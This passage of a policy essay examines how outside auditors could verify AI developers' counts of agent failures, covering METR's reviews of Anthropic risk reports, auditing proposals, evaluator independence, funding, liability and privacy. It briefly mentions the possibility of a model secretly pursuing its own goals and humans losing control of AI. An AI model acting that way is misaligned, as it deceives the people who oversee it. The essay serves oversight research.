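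An earlier review came closer to checking how Anthropic had coded individual answers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. The error was small, but readers could not have found it from a summary. METR also criticized the survey's small sample and coarse answer options. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence.

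### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent proposal, recommends that outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones a company had picked, so an auditor reviewing reason codes could question the codebook itself.

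Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors have more access and rely less on company statements, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers move to this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An audit of reason codes could probably reach the second level now, but it could not reach the fourth unless auditors could prove that the log was complete.

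They also argue that an audit's findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An error rate measured in March may not apply in June if the developer has replaced the agent, the codebook or the model that assigns the codes. The auditor could draw a small new sample after each change.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing. Companies' claims about whether humans might lose control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so she would rather have investigators produce and publish much more evidence. Her objection is strong for questions such as whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, but weaker for intervention codes, because an auditor can test a claim such as "we recorded 100 failures under this codebook." A company that publishes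 a failure rate without its codebook is making the kind of vague claim she describes.

Cotra also wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for others to judge them. For a classification audit, this would mean releasing the codebook, the sampling plan, the coders' level of agreement and, where privacy allows, worked examples. Le Noury and colleagues did something similar when they published their worksheets for Study 329.

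### Who appoints, who pays and who is liable

The developer currently decides whether an outside reviewer gets access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

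Evidence suggests that the need for access affects what evaluators publish. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with companies. For that reason, it let participants leave the project quietly and set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an auditor of failure codes would have to publish unflattering numbers routinely.

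An auditor's funding matters too, but may be easier to deal with. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. An auditor funded by donations doesn't need fees from the company, but still depends on it for access. A regulator could solve both problems by charging developers a levy and choosing the auditor. The review of Avandia suggests a company can pay for a credible audit if someone else requires it, since GSK funded the reevaluation that the FDA ordered.

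Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and by standardizing contracts so that companies could not shop for a friendly auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. New York's RAISE Act might have created demand for such auditors, but lawmakers dropped its requirement for third-party audits.

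If an auditor approves a failure rate that is far too low, a customer who relied on it may want compensation. The developer should remain responsible for its own classifications, or it could use the audit to avoid blame. The auditor's liability is harder to settle, because an auditor who follows every step can still draw a sample containing none of a log's 99 hidden failures. It would be fairer to hold auditors liable for skipping steps or suppressing findings than for every failure they miss. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal protection for auditing in good faith, on condition that the auditor follows established best practices.

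### What developers could object

Cost is a weak objection to an audit for the largest developers. In the example, the auditor would recode 400 events: the 300 sampled ones and the 100 that the developer had called failures. With two coders at 15 minutes per event, that comes to 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. Long agent sessions might take an hour each, which would raise the total to 20 weeks, compared with about 27 for METR's November assessment. Building a log that nobody can edit would cost more than the coding, and small developers might need a simpler version.

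Developers have some reason to limit auditors' access to transcripts. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Transcripts of agents doing AI research might reveal training methods, and attackers can target auditors too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public AI models, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Developers can reduce the risk by having a few auditors read the transcripts on the company's premises.

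The results of a classification audit are also much less sensitive than the evidence in METR's November assessment. Knowing that a company had missed 198 failures would teach a rival little about how to train a model. If a company must redact material, the auditor should at least know what it redacted. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After the November assessment, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

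Customers' privacy limits what any auditor should read, but an audit is still possible. A sample of 300 exposes far fewer people than a full search would. Developers could also start with sessions by their own employees, who can agree to the review as part of their jobs. Those results might not apply to the public, since employees know the agent's weaknesses and may step in sooner. For the most sensitive sessions, coders could read summaries, but someone other than the developer should check a few against the originals, because summaries can omit a lot, as Cruise's first crash report did.

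The objection about candor is the hardest to answer. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their notes may write less, or avoid the word "failure". NASA's aviation reporting system depends on a promise of confidentiality, which suggests that this fear is realistic. An audit can avoid some of the damage by excluding engineers' private discussions and working from the automatic log of what the agent and the user did. It should also report errors for the company as a whole without naming the people who chose the codes.

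Staff will probably still be somewhat less candid, because managers can pressure them even if the auditor names nobody. A developer that publishes a high error rate may also look worse than a competitor that has never allowed an audit. As long as audits are voluntary, the companies with the most accurate classifications have the most reason to agree to one.
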